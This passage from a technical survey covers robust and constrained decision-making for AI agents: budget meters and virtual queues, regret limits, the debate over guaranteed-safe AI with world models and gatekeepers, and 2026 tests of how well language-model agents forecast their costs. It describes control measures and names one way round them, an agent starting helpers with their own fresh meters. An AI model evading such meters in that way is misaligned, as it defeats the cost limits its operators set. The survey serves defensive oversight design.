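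The position changed twice in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, which Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) called a treasure trove. They include quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games (*OpenAI Math Collection*). Quasi-polynomial running times, such as $n^{\log n}$, grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

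In *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. When later costs count for less, one round of value iteration shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most $1-\gamma$ times what it was. A map with this property is called a contraction, and the true values are the only point it leaves unchanged. Repeating the map reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ in about $\tfrac1\gamma\log\tfrac1\varepsilon$ rounds, which is too many when $\gamma$ is exponentially small, as it can be when a simple stochastic game is converted to a discounted one.

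Their algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the true values, with one dimension for each of the $d$ states. In each round it shortens every side by an eighth, after working out which of the two opposite faces it can safely move inwards. To decide this, it solves smaller problems with half as many dimensions and combines many weak answers by majority vote. The number of operations is at most

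$$\Big(\log\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\Big)^{C\log^2 d}$$

for some constant $C$. This matters for theory more than for practice. With 1,000 states, $C=1$ and a logarithm of 100 in the brackets, the limit exceeds $10^{95}$.

A polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games, which Kalai lists among OpenAI's results, then appeared on 24 November. Combined with the translation by Latha and colleagues, it puts the robust threshold problem in P if the agent sees its state, the sets are rectangular and the model includes a list of their corners.

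Meeting that last condition can take a lot of computation. If an action has 20 possible outcomes, each with a probability within 0.01 of 0.05, the set has 184,756 corners. In each round of value iteration, a practical solver sorts the next states by expected cost and gives the highest-cost ones as much probability as their ranges allow, so it doesn't have to list the corners.

The operator also needs the strategy itself. Because a pure memoryless strategy suffices, a threshold algorithm can find one by deleting actions one at a time, restoring an action only if the bound fails without it, until each state has one action left. Knowing the best achievable average from every state helps less. For games without chance, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that finding optimal strategies is as hard as solving the game, even when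 those averages are already known. It becomes easy if the biases are known as well.

Planning for one bad model is not reliable either. In the example with careful work, if the probability of leaving the loop is about 0.075, ordinary and careful work both average 3.98, and no strategy can do better. An operator who optimises for this model alone might choose ordinary work, which would break the bound if the true probability were 0.05.

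Partial observation makes the problem much harder, as it does when the probabilities are known. A POMDP is a robust POMDP in which every set contains only one distribution, so the earlier hardness results also apply to robust POMDPs. Latha and colleagues show that the robust problem is still decidable over a fixed number of steps.

### When the uncertainties are linked

Rectangularity fails if one unknown fact affects several actions or states. Suppose an agent can send each task to either of two search services, and exactly one is down. A task costs 2 with the working service and 6 with the other. If the operator treats the two services as independent, both can be down in the worst case, and every task then costs 6.

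If nature instead has to choose which service is down before the agent acts, the agent can toss a fair coin and have an average cost of 4. Any pure memoryless strategy still has a worst-case cost of 6. If the same service stays down forever, an agent with memory can try one service, switch if it fails, and have a cost of 2 per task from then on. Randomness and memory help here, but not when the uncertainty is rectangular.

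*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) studies links of this kind, which connect the actions available in one state but don't connect different states. Wang and Si report that an optimal strategy may not exist, and that if one does, it may have to depend on the history. The paper also gives conditions under which a memoryless strategy, possibly a randomised one, is enough against an opponent that can react to the whole history. One sufficient condition is that the sets are closed and convex, and that in every model the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it soon leaves for good. Wang and Si note that randomised strategies may be inappropriate in some applications, including healthcare, because of fairness. For the two search services, if a memoryless agent can't use the coin, its worst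 case rises from 4 to 6.

The mathematics changes more when the unknown probabilities in different states are linked. Suppose a service fails with the same unknown probability $x$ on every call, and the agent pays a charge of 1 only if its first call fails and its second succeeds. The expected charge is $x(1-x)$, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $x=1/2$. Testing only $x=0$ and $x=1$ would suggest that the agent never pays the charge. Letting each call have its own failure probability would give a worst-case expected charge of 1.

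With more steps and more unknown probabilities, the expected cost can be any polynomial. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that comparing two strategies is hard when the uncertainties are linked and later rewards count for less. One of the two strategies in the proof earns nothing, so checking whether a single strategy stays below a bound in every model is also hard. The problem is complete for $\forall\mathbb R$, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real values of their variables. This class contains coNP and lies within PSPACE.

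### Adding a reward goal

The results about pure memoryless strategies concern a single quantity. If the agent must also earn a reward, the worst model for cost may not be the worst model for reward.

Suppose a light answer costs 2 and earns 0.6, as in the earlier examples. The agent can instead search for a document. If it finds one, the task costs 10 and earns 1.0; otherwise the task costs 4 and earns 0.6. The probability $u$ of finding a document is between 0.5 and 0.9. The average cost is highest when $u=0.9$, because reading a document adds to the cost, but the average reward is lowest when $u=0.5$.

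An agent that searches with probability $x$ on every task has an average cost of $2+(2+6u)x$ and an average reward of $0.6+0.4ux$. To keep cost within 4 even at $u=0.9$, it can search on at most 27% of tasks. At $u=0.5$, searching on 27% of tasks earns 0.654, but the agent could earn 0.68 if it knew $u$.

| Strategy | Average cost at $u=0.5$ | Average cost at $u=0.9$ | Average reward at $u=0.5$ | Average reward at $u=0.9$ |
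|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with probability 0.4 | 4.00 | 4.96 | 0.680 | 0.744 |
| Search with probability 0.27 | 3.35 | 4.00 | 0.654 | 0.697 |
| Search when the budget allows | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.680 | 0.697 |

The strategy in the last row tracks the total cost so far and searches only if the total would stay within 4 per task even if the search cost 10. This keeps the total within the allowance in every run, and the average cost settles at exactly 4. On average, a search costs $2+6u$ more than a light answer and earns $0.4u$ more, so it earns at least 0.04 more per extra unit of cost, whatever $u$ is. The agent uses two extra units per task on average, so its average reward is at least $0.6+2\cdot0.04=0.68$, even if $u$ changes from task to task.

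So an agent with two goals can need memory even when the uncertainty is rectangular. No memoryless strategy, randomised or not, can guarantee more than 0.654 while staying within the bound.

The standard methods also have problems with a set of models. A linear program describes a strategy by its occupation measure, but in a robust MDP the same strategy has a different occupation measure in each model. The penalty method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward to get a single quantity, but then considers only the model where that quantity is lowest. With a penalty of 0.04 per unit of cost, that model is $u=0.5$, where searching and answering lightly are equally good. The method correctly finds that 0.68 is the highest reward the agent can guarantee. But if the operator then mixes the two actions to use up the budget in that model, the agent searches on 40% of tasks and its average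 cost rises to 4.96 when $u$ is 0.9. A robust solver for constrained problems therefore has to check each bound against the model that is worst for that bound.

### A list of possible environments

Sometimes the operator knows that the environment is one of a few candidates, such as a service with or without a certain bug. The environment stays the same for the whole run, but the agent doesn't know which candidate it is. The agent sees the current state at every step and can use what happens to rule out candidates.

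*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two card games. In one, a card is missing from a pack of 52. The agent can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and has one guess at the missing card. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, it guesses correctly with probability 1. In the other game, the pack has an extra copy of one card, and the agent has to say which. By looking at enough cards and naming the most frequent one, it can make its chance of error as small as it likes, but never zero.

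If the list of environments can be of any length, deciding whether the agent can win with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete. The same holds for winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1. These problems are hard partly because the agent has to remember which environments remain possible, and 30 candidates have more than a billion subsets. For any fixed number of environments, both problems are in P. If the agent only has to win with a lower probability, it may need to randomise, and the problem is NP-hard even with two environments and no loops. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best achievable probability, but it may need doubly exponential memory. No algorithm can approximate this probability for POMDPs in general.

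The hardness result is for objectives about which events happen or recur, but it carries over to average cost. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a target and nothing afterwards. The average cost of a run is then 0 if the agent reaches the target and 1 if it never does. So a strategy has an expected average cost of 0 in every environment exactly when it reaches the target with probability 1 in all of them, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-hard.

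If the list of possible models is short, learning can lower the average cost. Suppose the probability of leaving the retry loop is either 0.05 or 0.2 and never changes. The agent can start with ordinary work and time its first ten visits to the loop. If those visits last more than 100 steps in total, it switches permanently to careful work. This test is wrong less than 3% of the time in either environment. The expected long-run average cost is about 3.98 if the probability is 0.05 and 3.93 if it is 0.2, whereas careful work from the start averages 3.98 in both. The trial takes about 10,000 steps, and exceeding the bound during it does not affect the long-run average. But the bound is no longer guaranteed if the environment can change, because visits to the loop may be short during the trial and long afterwards.

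### How many samples it takes to learn a robust strategy

An operator who has a simulator instead of a table of transition probabilities has to estimate the probabilities from samples. The estimates differ from the simulator's probabilities because the number of samples is finite, and the simulator's probabilities differ from those of the real environment. More samples reduce only the first error, so the operator has to supply a limit $\sigma$ on the second, measured as the total variation distance in each row.

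Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determine how many samples are needed to find a strategy whose worst-case average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their result applies equally to costs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $H_0$ be the span of the bias for an optimal strategy in the simulator, and $H_\sigma$ the corresponding span in the robust problem. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples per state-action pair is

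$$N\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}&\text{if }\varepsilon\ge\sigma H_0,\\[2pt]\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2&\text{if }\varepsilon<\sigma H_0.\end{cases}$$

The quantity $\sigma H_0$ is the error bound from the previous section, the size of the error times the span of the bias. If it is below $\varepsilon$, the operator can ignore the gap between simulator and reality and solve the ordinary problem. Otherwise, robustness requires more samples. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma=0.01$ and both spans equal to 100, the number doubles from about one million per pair to two million. If the robust span is 1,000 instead, the number rises to about 100 million. Yang and colleagues prove that any combination of the two spans can occur, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples in general.

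With these numbers, the strategy is guaranteed to be close to the best robust one, but it may still exceed a given bound. To guarantee an average cost of at most 4, the operator needs a model in which the best worst-case average is at most $4-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ converted back to the original units.

*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm that updates a value for each state-action pair directly from samples, without estimating the transition probabilities. Each update averages the new estimate with the starting one, giving the starting one less and less weight. This keeps the process stable where plain value iteration may not converge. The number of samples grows with the square of the span. The analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in every model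 and under every strategy. This excludes a retry loop with no way out, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a range that reaches 0.

### Are robust strategies too cautious?

Engelen and colleagues describe the usual complaint that the hardest environments determine what a robust strategy does, even if those environments are unlikely or the agent could quickly rule them out. In the retry loop, an operator who chooses careful work incurs a cost of 3.98 per step, although ordinary work would cost 3.93 if the probability of leaving were 0.2.

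Someone who needs the bound to hold has to accept the extra 0.05 per step to be safe when the probability of leaving the loop is 0.05 as well as when it is 0.2. The complaint is more serious when the set contains models that could not occur. Suppose the operator is unsure how often the agent enters and leaves the loop, but knows that the probability of entering is always one hundredth of the probability of leaving. With ordinary work at 3.9, the average is then 3.96 for every leaving probability from 0.05 to 0.2. A rectangular model ignores the link between the two probabilities and combines the highest probability of entering, 0.002, with the lowest probability of leaving, 0.05. This gives an average of 4.13, so the operator would reject a strategy that is safe in every model that could occur. A narrower set or a model that keeps the link would avoid this, though links between states can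 make the bound harder to check.

Another response is to minimise regret, the difference between what a strategy achieves in a model and what the best strategy for that model would achieve. This is less pessimistic, because a model in which every strategy does badly no longer dominates the choice. But low regret doesn't keep cost below a bound. In the retry-loop example, ordinary work has its largest regret, 0.04, when the probability of leaving is 0.05, and careful work has its largest, 0.05, when that probability is 0.2. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects ordinary work, which breaks the bound.

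Engelen and colleagues propose preparing several strategies in advance and letting the agent choose among them as it learns about its environment. Their example is a machine part with an unknown amount of slip $p$ between 0 and 1. With a calibration $c$, it works with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. A single calibration of 1/2 can fall short of the best one by as much as 1/4. If the agent can choose among 0, 1/2 and 1, the largest shortfall is 1/16, and with five evenly spaced calibrations it is 1/64. These figures assume the agent always picks the best available calibration, and leave out what it loses while learning which one that is.

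Such portfolios are also hard to verify. Checking that a given portfolio keeps regret below a limit is $\forall\mathbb R$-complete, even with rectangular uncertainty and no loops. An operator with a cost bound can avoid this check by allowing only strategies that each keep the bound in every model. The agent can then switch among them to earn more reward. If it switches only a limited number of times, its long-run average cost stays within the bound even when it picks the wrong strategy.

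## What can be guaranteed about an environment nobody has modelled?

A robust strategy still depends on a model, because someone has to list the states and say how far each probability can vary. An agent that browses the web or runs code on other people's machines will meet situations that no such list contains. Its operator may want to guarantee both that cost stays below the bound and that the agent earns a good reward within it. Keeping cost below the bound requires no model of the environment, because a program outside the agent can add up the costs and stop the agent before the total exceeds the bound. Guaranteeing a good reward is much harder, and partly impossible in an arbitrary environment.

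### A budget meter

Suppose the program keeps a balance that starts at 100 units. Before each action, it blocks the action if the cost could exceed the balance. Afterwards it subtracts the actual cost and adds an allowance of 4 units, capping the balance at 100. Network engineers use the same method, called a token bucket, to limit traffic.

Let $b_t$ be the balance before step $t$ and $c_t$ the cost of that step. Then $b_{t+1}\le b_t-c_t+4$, and adding this up over any $T$ consecutive steps gives

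$$\sum c_t\ \le\ 4T+b_{\text{first}}-b_{\text{last}}\ \le\ 4T+100,$$

because the balance is never above 100 or below zero. The average cost is therefore at most 5 over 100 steps and at most 4.1 over 1,000. The proof contains no probabilities. It covers every run, including runs in which the environment changes or someone tries to make the agent overspend.

The meter does not ensure that the agent uses deep mode where it helps most. In the earlier example, half of the tasks are routine and half are tricky. Suppose the agent uses deep mode whenever the meter allows it. After 16 deep answers the balance is down to 4, and from then on the agent repeats a cycle of three light answers followed by a deep one, whatever the task. It earns 0.7 on average, although it could earn 0.75 by saving its deep answers for tricky tasks.

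### What the meter needs

The limit of $4T+100$ holds only if the meter counts every cost. If it records 80% of the agent's costs, a recorded average of 4 is a true average of 5. A meter that omits the tokens a model rereads can miss far more than 20%. If the agent starts ten helpers, each with its own new meter, the group's limit rises by $40T+1{,}000$, so the agent and its helpers should all share one meter.

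The meter also needs an upper limit on each action's cost before the action starts. For a model call, a program can set this limit by capping the length of the answer. Without a limit, the meter can block further spending only after the money is gone, and a single call can overspend by any amount. A limit that is too cautious can rule out useful actions. For example, a meter that stores at most 100 will always block an action that usually costs 5 but might cost 150.

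When bills arrive late, the meter can subtract the largest possible cost immediately and refund the difference when the bill comes. Total cost counted from the start then stays within $4T+100$, but the amounts held back may force the agent to slow down.

Finally, the agent must always have an action its balance can cover or a way to stop. In the retry loop, each step costs 10 and the balance gains 4, so a full balance of 100 falls by 6 per step and covers only 16 steps. If the agent can then wait at zero cost, it can retry in two out of every five steps and still average 4, which keeps it within the bound, though it may never get anything done.

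Suppose the loop is a job on a rented machine, which restarts itself and costs 10 per step whether or not the agent does anything. The meter can block the agent's actions, but the charges continue. After 1,000 steps they total 10,000, which exceeds the limit of 4,100. The operator needs a way to shut the machine down, and if that costs 30, the meter must block any action that could leave less than 30 in the balance. Setting this reserve requires knowing which actions create lasting charges and how much it costs to end them, so it still takes some knowledge of the environment, though much less than a full model.

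### Virtual queues

A meter can also record how far the agent has overspent. For an allowance of $\rho$ per step, let

$$Q(t+1)=\max\big(Q(t)+c(t)-\rho,\ 0\big),\qquad Q(0)=0.$$

Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, calls this a virtual queue, because costs join it like customers and the allowance serves them. The maximum is at least as large as its first term, so $Q(t+1)-Q(t)\ge c(t)-\rho$. Adding this up from step 0 to step $T-1$ gives

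$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(t)\ \le\ \rho T+Q(T).$$

If the queue grows more slowly than $T$, the long-run average cost is at most $\rho$. The budget meter is a special case. With $\rho=4$, its balance is always $100-Q$, and it blocks any action that could push $Q$ above 100.

Neely's drift-plus-penalty method uses the queue to choose actions as well as to count costs. At each step, the agent sees the current task and picks the action with the largest value of

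$$V\cdot\text{reward}-Q(t)\cdot\text{cost},$$

where $V$ is a positive number that the operator sets. The ratio $Q/V$ works as a penalty per unit of cost, which rises when the agent overspends and falls when it saves.

For the original deep/light agent, deep mode earns 0.4 more and costs 8 more, so the agent chooses it when $Q<0.05V$. With $V=1{,}000$, it gives nine deep answers in a row, which brings $Q$ to 54, and then repeats the cycle light, light, light, deep. Without the agent solving the linear program, the penalty $Q/V$ settles close to 0.05, the multiplier on the cost bound in the program's dual.

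The agent chooses deep mode for a routine task when $Q<25$ and for a tricky one when $Q<75$. The queue never exceeds 81, so total cost never exceeds $4T+81$. Neely proves that the expected average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $B/V$, where $B$ is an upper bound on half the mean squared difference between cost and allowance. Here $B$ is at most 18, so the agent's expected average reward is at least $0.75-0.018$, even though it doesn't know how common tricky tasks are. A larger $V$ brings the reward closer to the optimum but lets the queue grow longer. In general, setting $V=1/\varepsilon$ brings both reward and cost to within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of their targets after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

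This result needs stronger assumptions than the budget meter does. Tasks must arrive independently from one fixed distribution, though the agent doesn't have to know that distribution. The agent must see each task before it acts and know what every option would earn and cost. The mean squared cost must be bounded, and some strategy must meet the cost bound. The proof of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate also requires a multiplier like the one in the dual. Most importantly, the agent's actions can't affect which task comes next, which rules out the retry loop and most other MDPs.

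Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In *Distributed stochastic optimization via correlated scheduling* (2013), the method still meets its long-run constraints when costs arrive a fixed number of steps late, though its performance guarantee weakens as the delay grows. *Low Power Dynamic Scheduling for Computing Systems* (2011) applies the method to smartphones and servers, where jobs take different lengths of time. It notes that such algorithms often still work when events are not independent.

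### Why no learner can match hindsight

In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) asked how well an agent can do when the environment follows no fixed distribution. At each step, the agent and the environment choose at the same time, and their choices determine the expected reward and cost. The environment can follow any rule, even one that reacts to the agent's past actions.

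Guarantees for an unmodelled environment compare the agent's reward with the reward in hindsight. This is the best average reward that a fixed mix of actions could have earned within the cost bound, if the agent had known in advance how often the environment would make each choice. Learners can match this benchmark in the long run when there is no cost bound, but sometimes can't when there is one.

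The counterexample has two actions and two kinds of step. Adding 1 to every cost and to the bound gives an equivalent version with no negative costs, in which average cost must be at most 1:

| Action | Quiet step | Busy step |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Earns 1, costs 0 | Earns 1, costs 2 |
| Cautious | Earns 0, costs 0 | Loses 1, costs 0 |

If at most half of the steps are busy, the agent can always act boldly, stay within the bound and earn an average reward of 1. If every step is busy, it can act boldly only half the time, and its average reward is 0.

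The environment can defeat any learner by starting with busy steps and continuing them until bold actions make up at most three quarters of the agent's actions so far. It then provides an equal number of quiet steps and starts again. The agent must eventually become more cautious, or the busy steps never end and its average cost stays above 1.5.

But each time a quiet stretch ends, exactly half of all steps so far have been busy, so the reward in hindsight is 1. The agent was cautious in at least a quarter of the steps before that stretch, and those steps make up at least half of all steps so far, so it has been cautious at least one eighth of the time. A cautious action never earns more than 0, so the agent's average reward is at most 7/8.

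The agent can't tell whether quiet steps will follow. It should keep acting boldly if they will, but otherwise doing so would break the bound.

Mannor and colleagues also work out how much reward an agent can guarantee. In this example, if a share $q$ of the steps is busy, the agent can guarantee a long-run average reward of $1-q$ while keeping the bound. At $q=1/2$ this is 0.5, half the hindsight reward. In general, the agent can guarantee the convex hull of the hindsight reward, which is the highest convex curve that nowhere exceeds it. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more.

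To achieve this, the agent forecasts the environment's next choice and picks the mix of actions that would be best if the forecast were right. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that about 70% of the steps forecast as "70% busy" turn out to be busy. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way to produce such forecasts, and they tested simpler methods on deciding when a computer's processor should sleep.

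The impossibility disappears if costs depend only on the agent's own actions. The agent can then match the reward in hindsight, however the rewards change. This applies to the deep/light agent when its costs are fixed at 10 and 2. Fixed prices also give the meter its upper limits, so they help with both guarantees.

### Saving for an unknown future

An agent with a fixed total budget has to decide how much to save. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and costs until time or some resource runs out. The agent can't spend after that, so only its reward is uncertain.

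One of their examples can be illustrated with 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500. Skipping a round costs nothing and earns nothing. Acting costs 1. It earns 0.5 in each of the first 500 rounds, and in the last 500 it earns either 1 every time or nothing every time. The agent can't know which in advance.

The benchmark is the best fixed probability of acting. If the later rounds give rewards, this probability is one half, which earns 375. If they don't, it is one, which earns 250. An agent that spends 400 units in the first half earns 300 or 200 respectively, which is four fifths of the benchmark in both cases. Spending more in the first half lowers its earnings when the later rounds give rewards, and spending less lowers them when they don't, so no agent can guarantee more than four fifths of the benchmark.

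Immorlica and colleagues extend this example to prove that the benchmark can exceed the agent's reward by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even with two options and one resource. They also give an algorithm that nearly achieves this factor. A benchmark that can change its action at any time is even harder to match. For $T$ rounds and a budget of $B$, the factor can then be at least $T/B^2$, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds and a budget of 10.

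These are worst cases, and extra structure can help. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) notes that in some related allocation problems the factor stays constant as the number of rounds grows. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) reports an algorithm for problems with a single resource, where every action uses at least some known minimum amount. Its average shortfall shrinks towards zero, though more slowly when that minimum is small.

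### Easier benchmarks and slower change

An agent can do well against a benchmark that is not allowed to save over long periods. Neely (2010), in *Universal Scheduling for Networks with Arbitrary Traffic, Channels, and Mobility*, applies the virtual-queue method to an arbitrary sequence of events, with no probabilities at all. The benchmark is a planner that sees $W$ steps ahead but has to keep the bound within every window of $W$ steps. Over $R$ windows, the agent falls short of this planner by at most

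$$\frac{B_1W}{V}+\frac{B_2V}{RW},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are constants that the operator can calculate in advance. With $W=100$, $V=10{,}000$ and a million steps, the shortfall is at most $0.01\,(B_1+B_2)$.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. In the example with 1,000 rounds, a planner that must keep to its allowance in every window of 100 steps can't save budget from the first half for the second, even if that would be better. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, avoid the impossibility in a similar way, by using a benchmark that must meet its budget over shorter windows.

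Neely's result again requires that the agent have an "idle action" at every step, meaning an option that satisfies the bound by itself. The agent must also see each event before acting, and its actions can't affect later events.

When actions do have lasting effects, no learner can guarantee the best achievable average reward, even in a much simpler problem. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and another leads to nothing forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can guarantee an expected average of only 1/2, because it learns which door was right only after its choice has become irreversible. A budget meter would still work here, because it doesn't depend on where the doors lead.

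Researchers studying learning in constrained MDPs usually avoid this problem by dividing time into episodes, each of which starts afresh, so a bad choice can do harm only until its episode ends. They measure regret, which here means the total reward the agent loses compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and violation, the total amount by which the agent's cost exceeds the bound.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reviews known guarantees for the simpler bandit setting. If rewards and costs come from fixed distributions, an algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing in proportion to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that averages about 0.001 per round. If costs can change arbitrarily, Mannor and colleagues showed that no algorithm can keep both small. Algorithms for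 that case usually keep violation small, but their regret is measured against only a fraction of the best reward.

Some work covers intermediate cases. One method keeps regret and constraint violation each to about $\sqrt T+C$ over $T$ rounds, where $C$ measures how much the rewards and costs change during that time. With a million rounds and $C=10{,}000$, that is about 0.011 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. If $C$ is as large as $T$, the bound guarantees nothing.

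This method limits positive violation, so a cost below the bound in one round can't make up for a cost above it in another. With a bound of 4, an agent whose strategies have costs of 2 and 6 in alternate rounds has an average cost of 4, but its positive violation averages 1 per round.

Recent papers on constrained MDPs treat different combinations of fixed and changing conditions. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) covers both costs that follow fixed distributions and costs that change arbitrarily, without the common assumption that some strategy can keep cost strictly below the bound. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) lets rewards change arbitrarily while costs follow fixed distributions. This suits an agent whose tasks change in value while its suppliers' prices stay much the same.

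### Do guarantees need a world model?

A meter covers only the costs it can measure. An agent may also overload a stranger's server, waste other people's time or cause damage that nobody notices for months. Some researchers want mathematical guarantees about such effects too, but disagree about whether anyone can model the world well enough to get them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should if possible include more outcomes than could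 really occur.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data. Higher levels use learned models, then models that human experts have checked, then models derived from physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. The meter's limit of $4T+100$ comes close to level 5, since it holds in every world that satisfies the meter's conditions.

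For the levels in between, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the result holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The proof doesn't establish $\varepsilon$, so someone has to justify it with evidence from outside the model.

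In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check didn't cover the landing or possible transistor faults in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Similarly, a proof can show that a budget meter's code subtracts every recorded cost correctly, but not that the supplier's price list is right.

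Dickson also says supporters of the approach hope for failure rates of zero. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe replied that this is unfair, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

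Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. An operator can test whether a meter records every invoice and whether the off switch works, but a guarantee that an agent never harms a stranger's computer requires assumptions about computers the operator has never seen.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, a proof would need to describe all the ways the program could harm other systems. The commenter considers this far beyond existing methods, although proofs that a program itself behaves as intended are within reach.

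Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He wants to start with infrastructure, including hardware that sets hard limits on how much computing power an AI system can use. Such hardware would enforce a budget that the agent's software can't bypass. It wouldn't need a model of what the agent does with its computing power, but it also wouldn't limit the harm the agent does within that budget.

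Critics also dispute the idea of erring on the side of caution. Caution is easy with prices. If a call costs between 2 and 10, the meter can count it as 10. But if a request might crash a hospital's server, the only safe upper limit on its cost may be so high that the meter blocks every request, which would make the guarantee correct but useless. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be both correct and useful. Another commenter asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, which would matter for an agent that could persuade people to spend money.

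Monitoring an AI system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee may depend on conditions that stop holding. The first of these critics supports monitoring but overlooks this when saying that it would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. For example, a meter's limit can be proved and still fail if a supplier adds a charge that the meter doesn't record. Comparing the meter with the monthly invoice would reveal the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to audits or monitoring during use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep improving their model as they act and detect when they depart from their specification. It sets out a research programme and points to early results on parts of it.

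The largest planned test of the approach did not go ahead as designed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. ARIA (2025) invited teams to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a formal world model to check the actions of other AI agents, for example when they manage physical infrastructure. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would concentrate on the mathematical tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. It later cancelled the work on the gatekeeper.

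The decision doesn't settle the dispute, since ARIA didn't make the change because world models had failed. The programme has since moved towards applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first areas. Engineers design much of the environment in both areas and can describe it precisely, so it is easier to model than a hospital or an economy.

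## How well do language-model agents keep to budgets in experiments?

A budget meter can stop an agent from overspending, but to finish its work within the budget, the agent also has to judge what its next steps will cost and when to give up. Several experiments from 2026 test how well language models do this. Some set a hard cap on each task, while others bound the average over many tasks, as most of the theory does.

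### Forecasting the remaining cost

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate, partway through a task, how much more they will spend. They used GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*).

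The study used four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. In Search-R1, it answers questions that require several searches, and in SWE-bench, it fixes reported bugs in software projects. In Warehouse, which uses real company data, it manages stock for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and storage space.

Each model ran 128 times per environment (64 on SWE-bench) without having to keep to a budget. The researchers then replayed each run and, at every turn before the last, asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost. The model could also say that the task could no longer be finished within a given budget, which was 2,500 tokens in Sokoban.

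In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. The best result was Gemini's in Warehouse, where 50.2% of its ranges contained the true remaining cost. Models that did the task well did not always forecast well. On Search-R1, Opus solved more tasks than Sonnet (75.8% versus 71.1%), but fewer of its ranges were right (23.1% versus 36.5%). In Warehouse, multiplying the average spending per turn by the number of turns left often predicted how much more money would be spent about as well as the models did.

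The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible in more than 70% of forecasts after the agent had used 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

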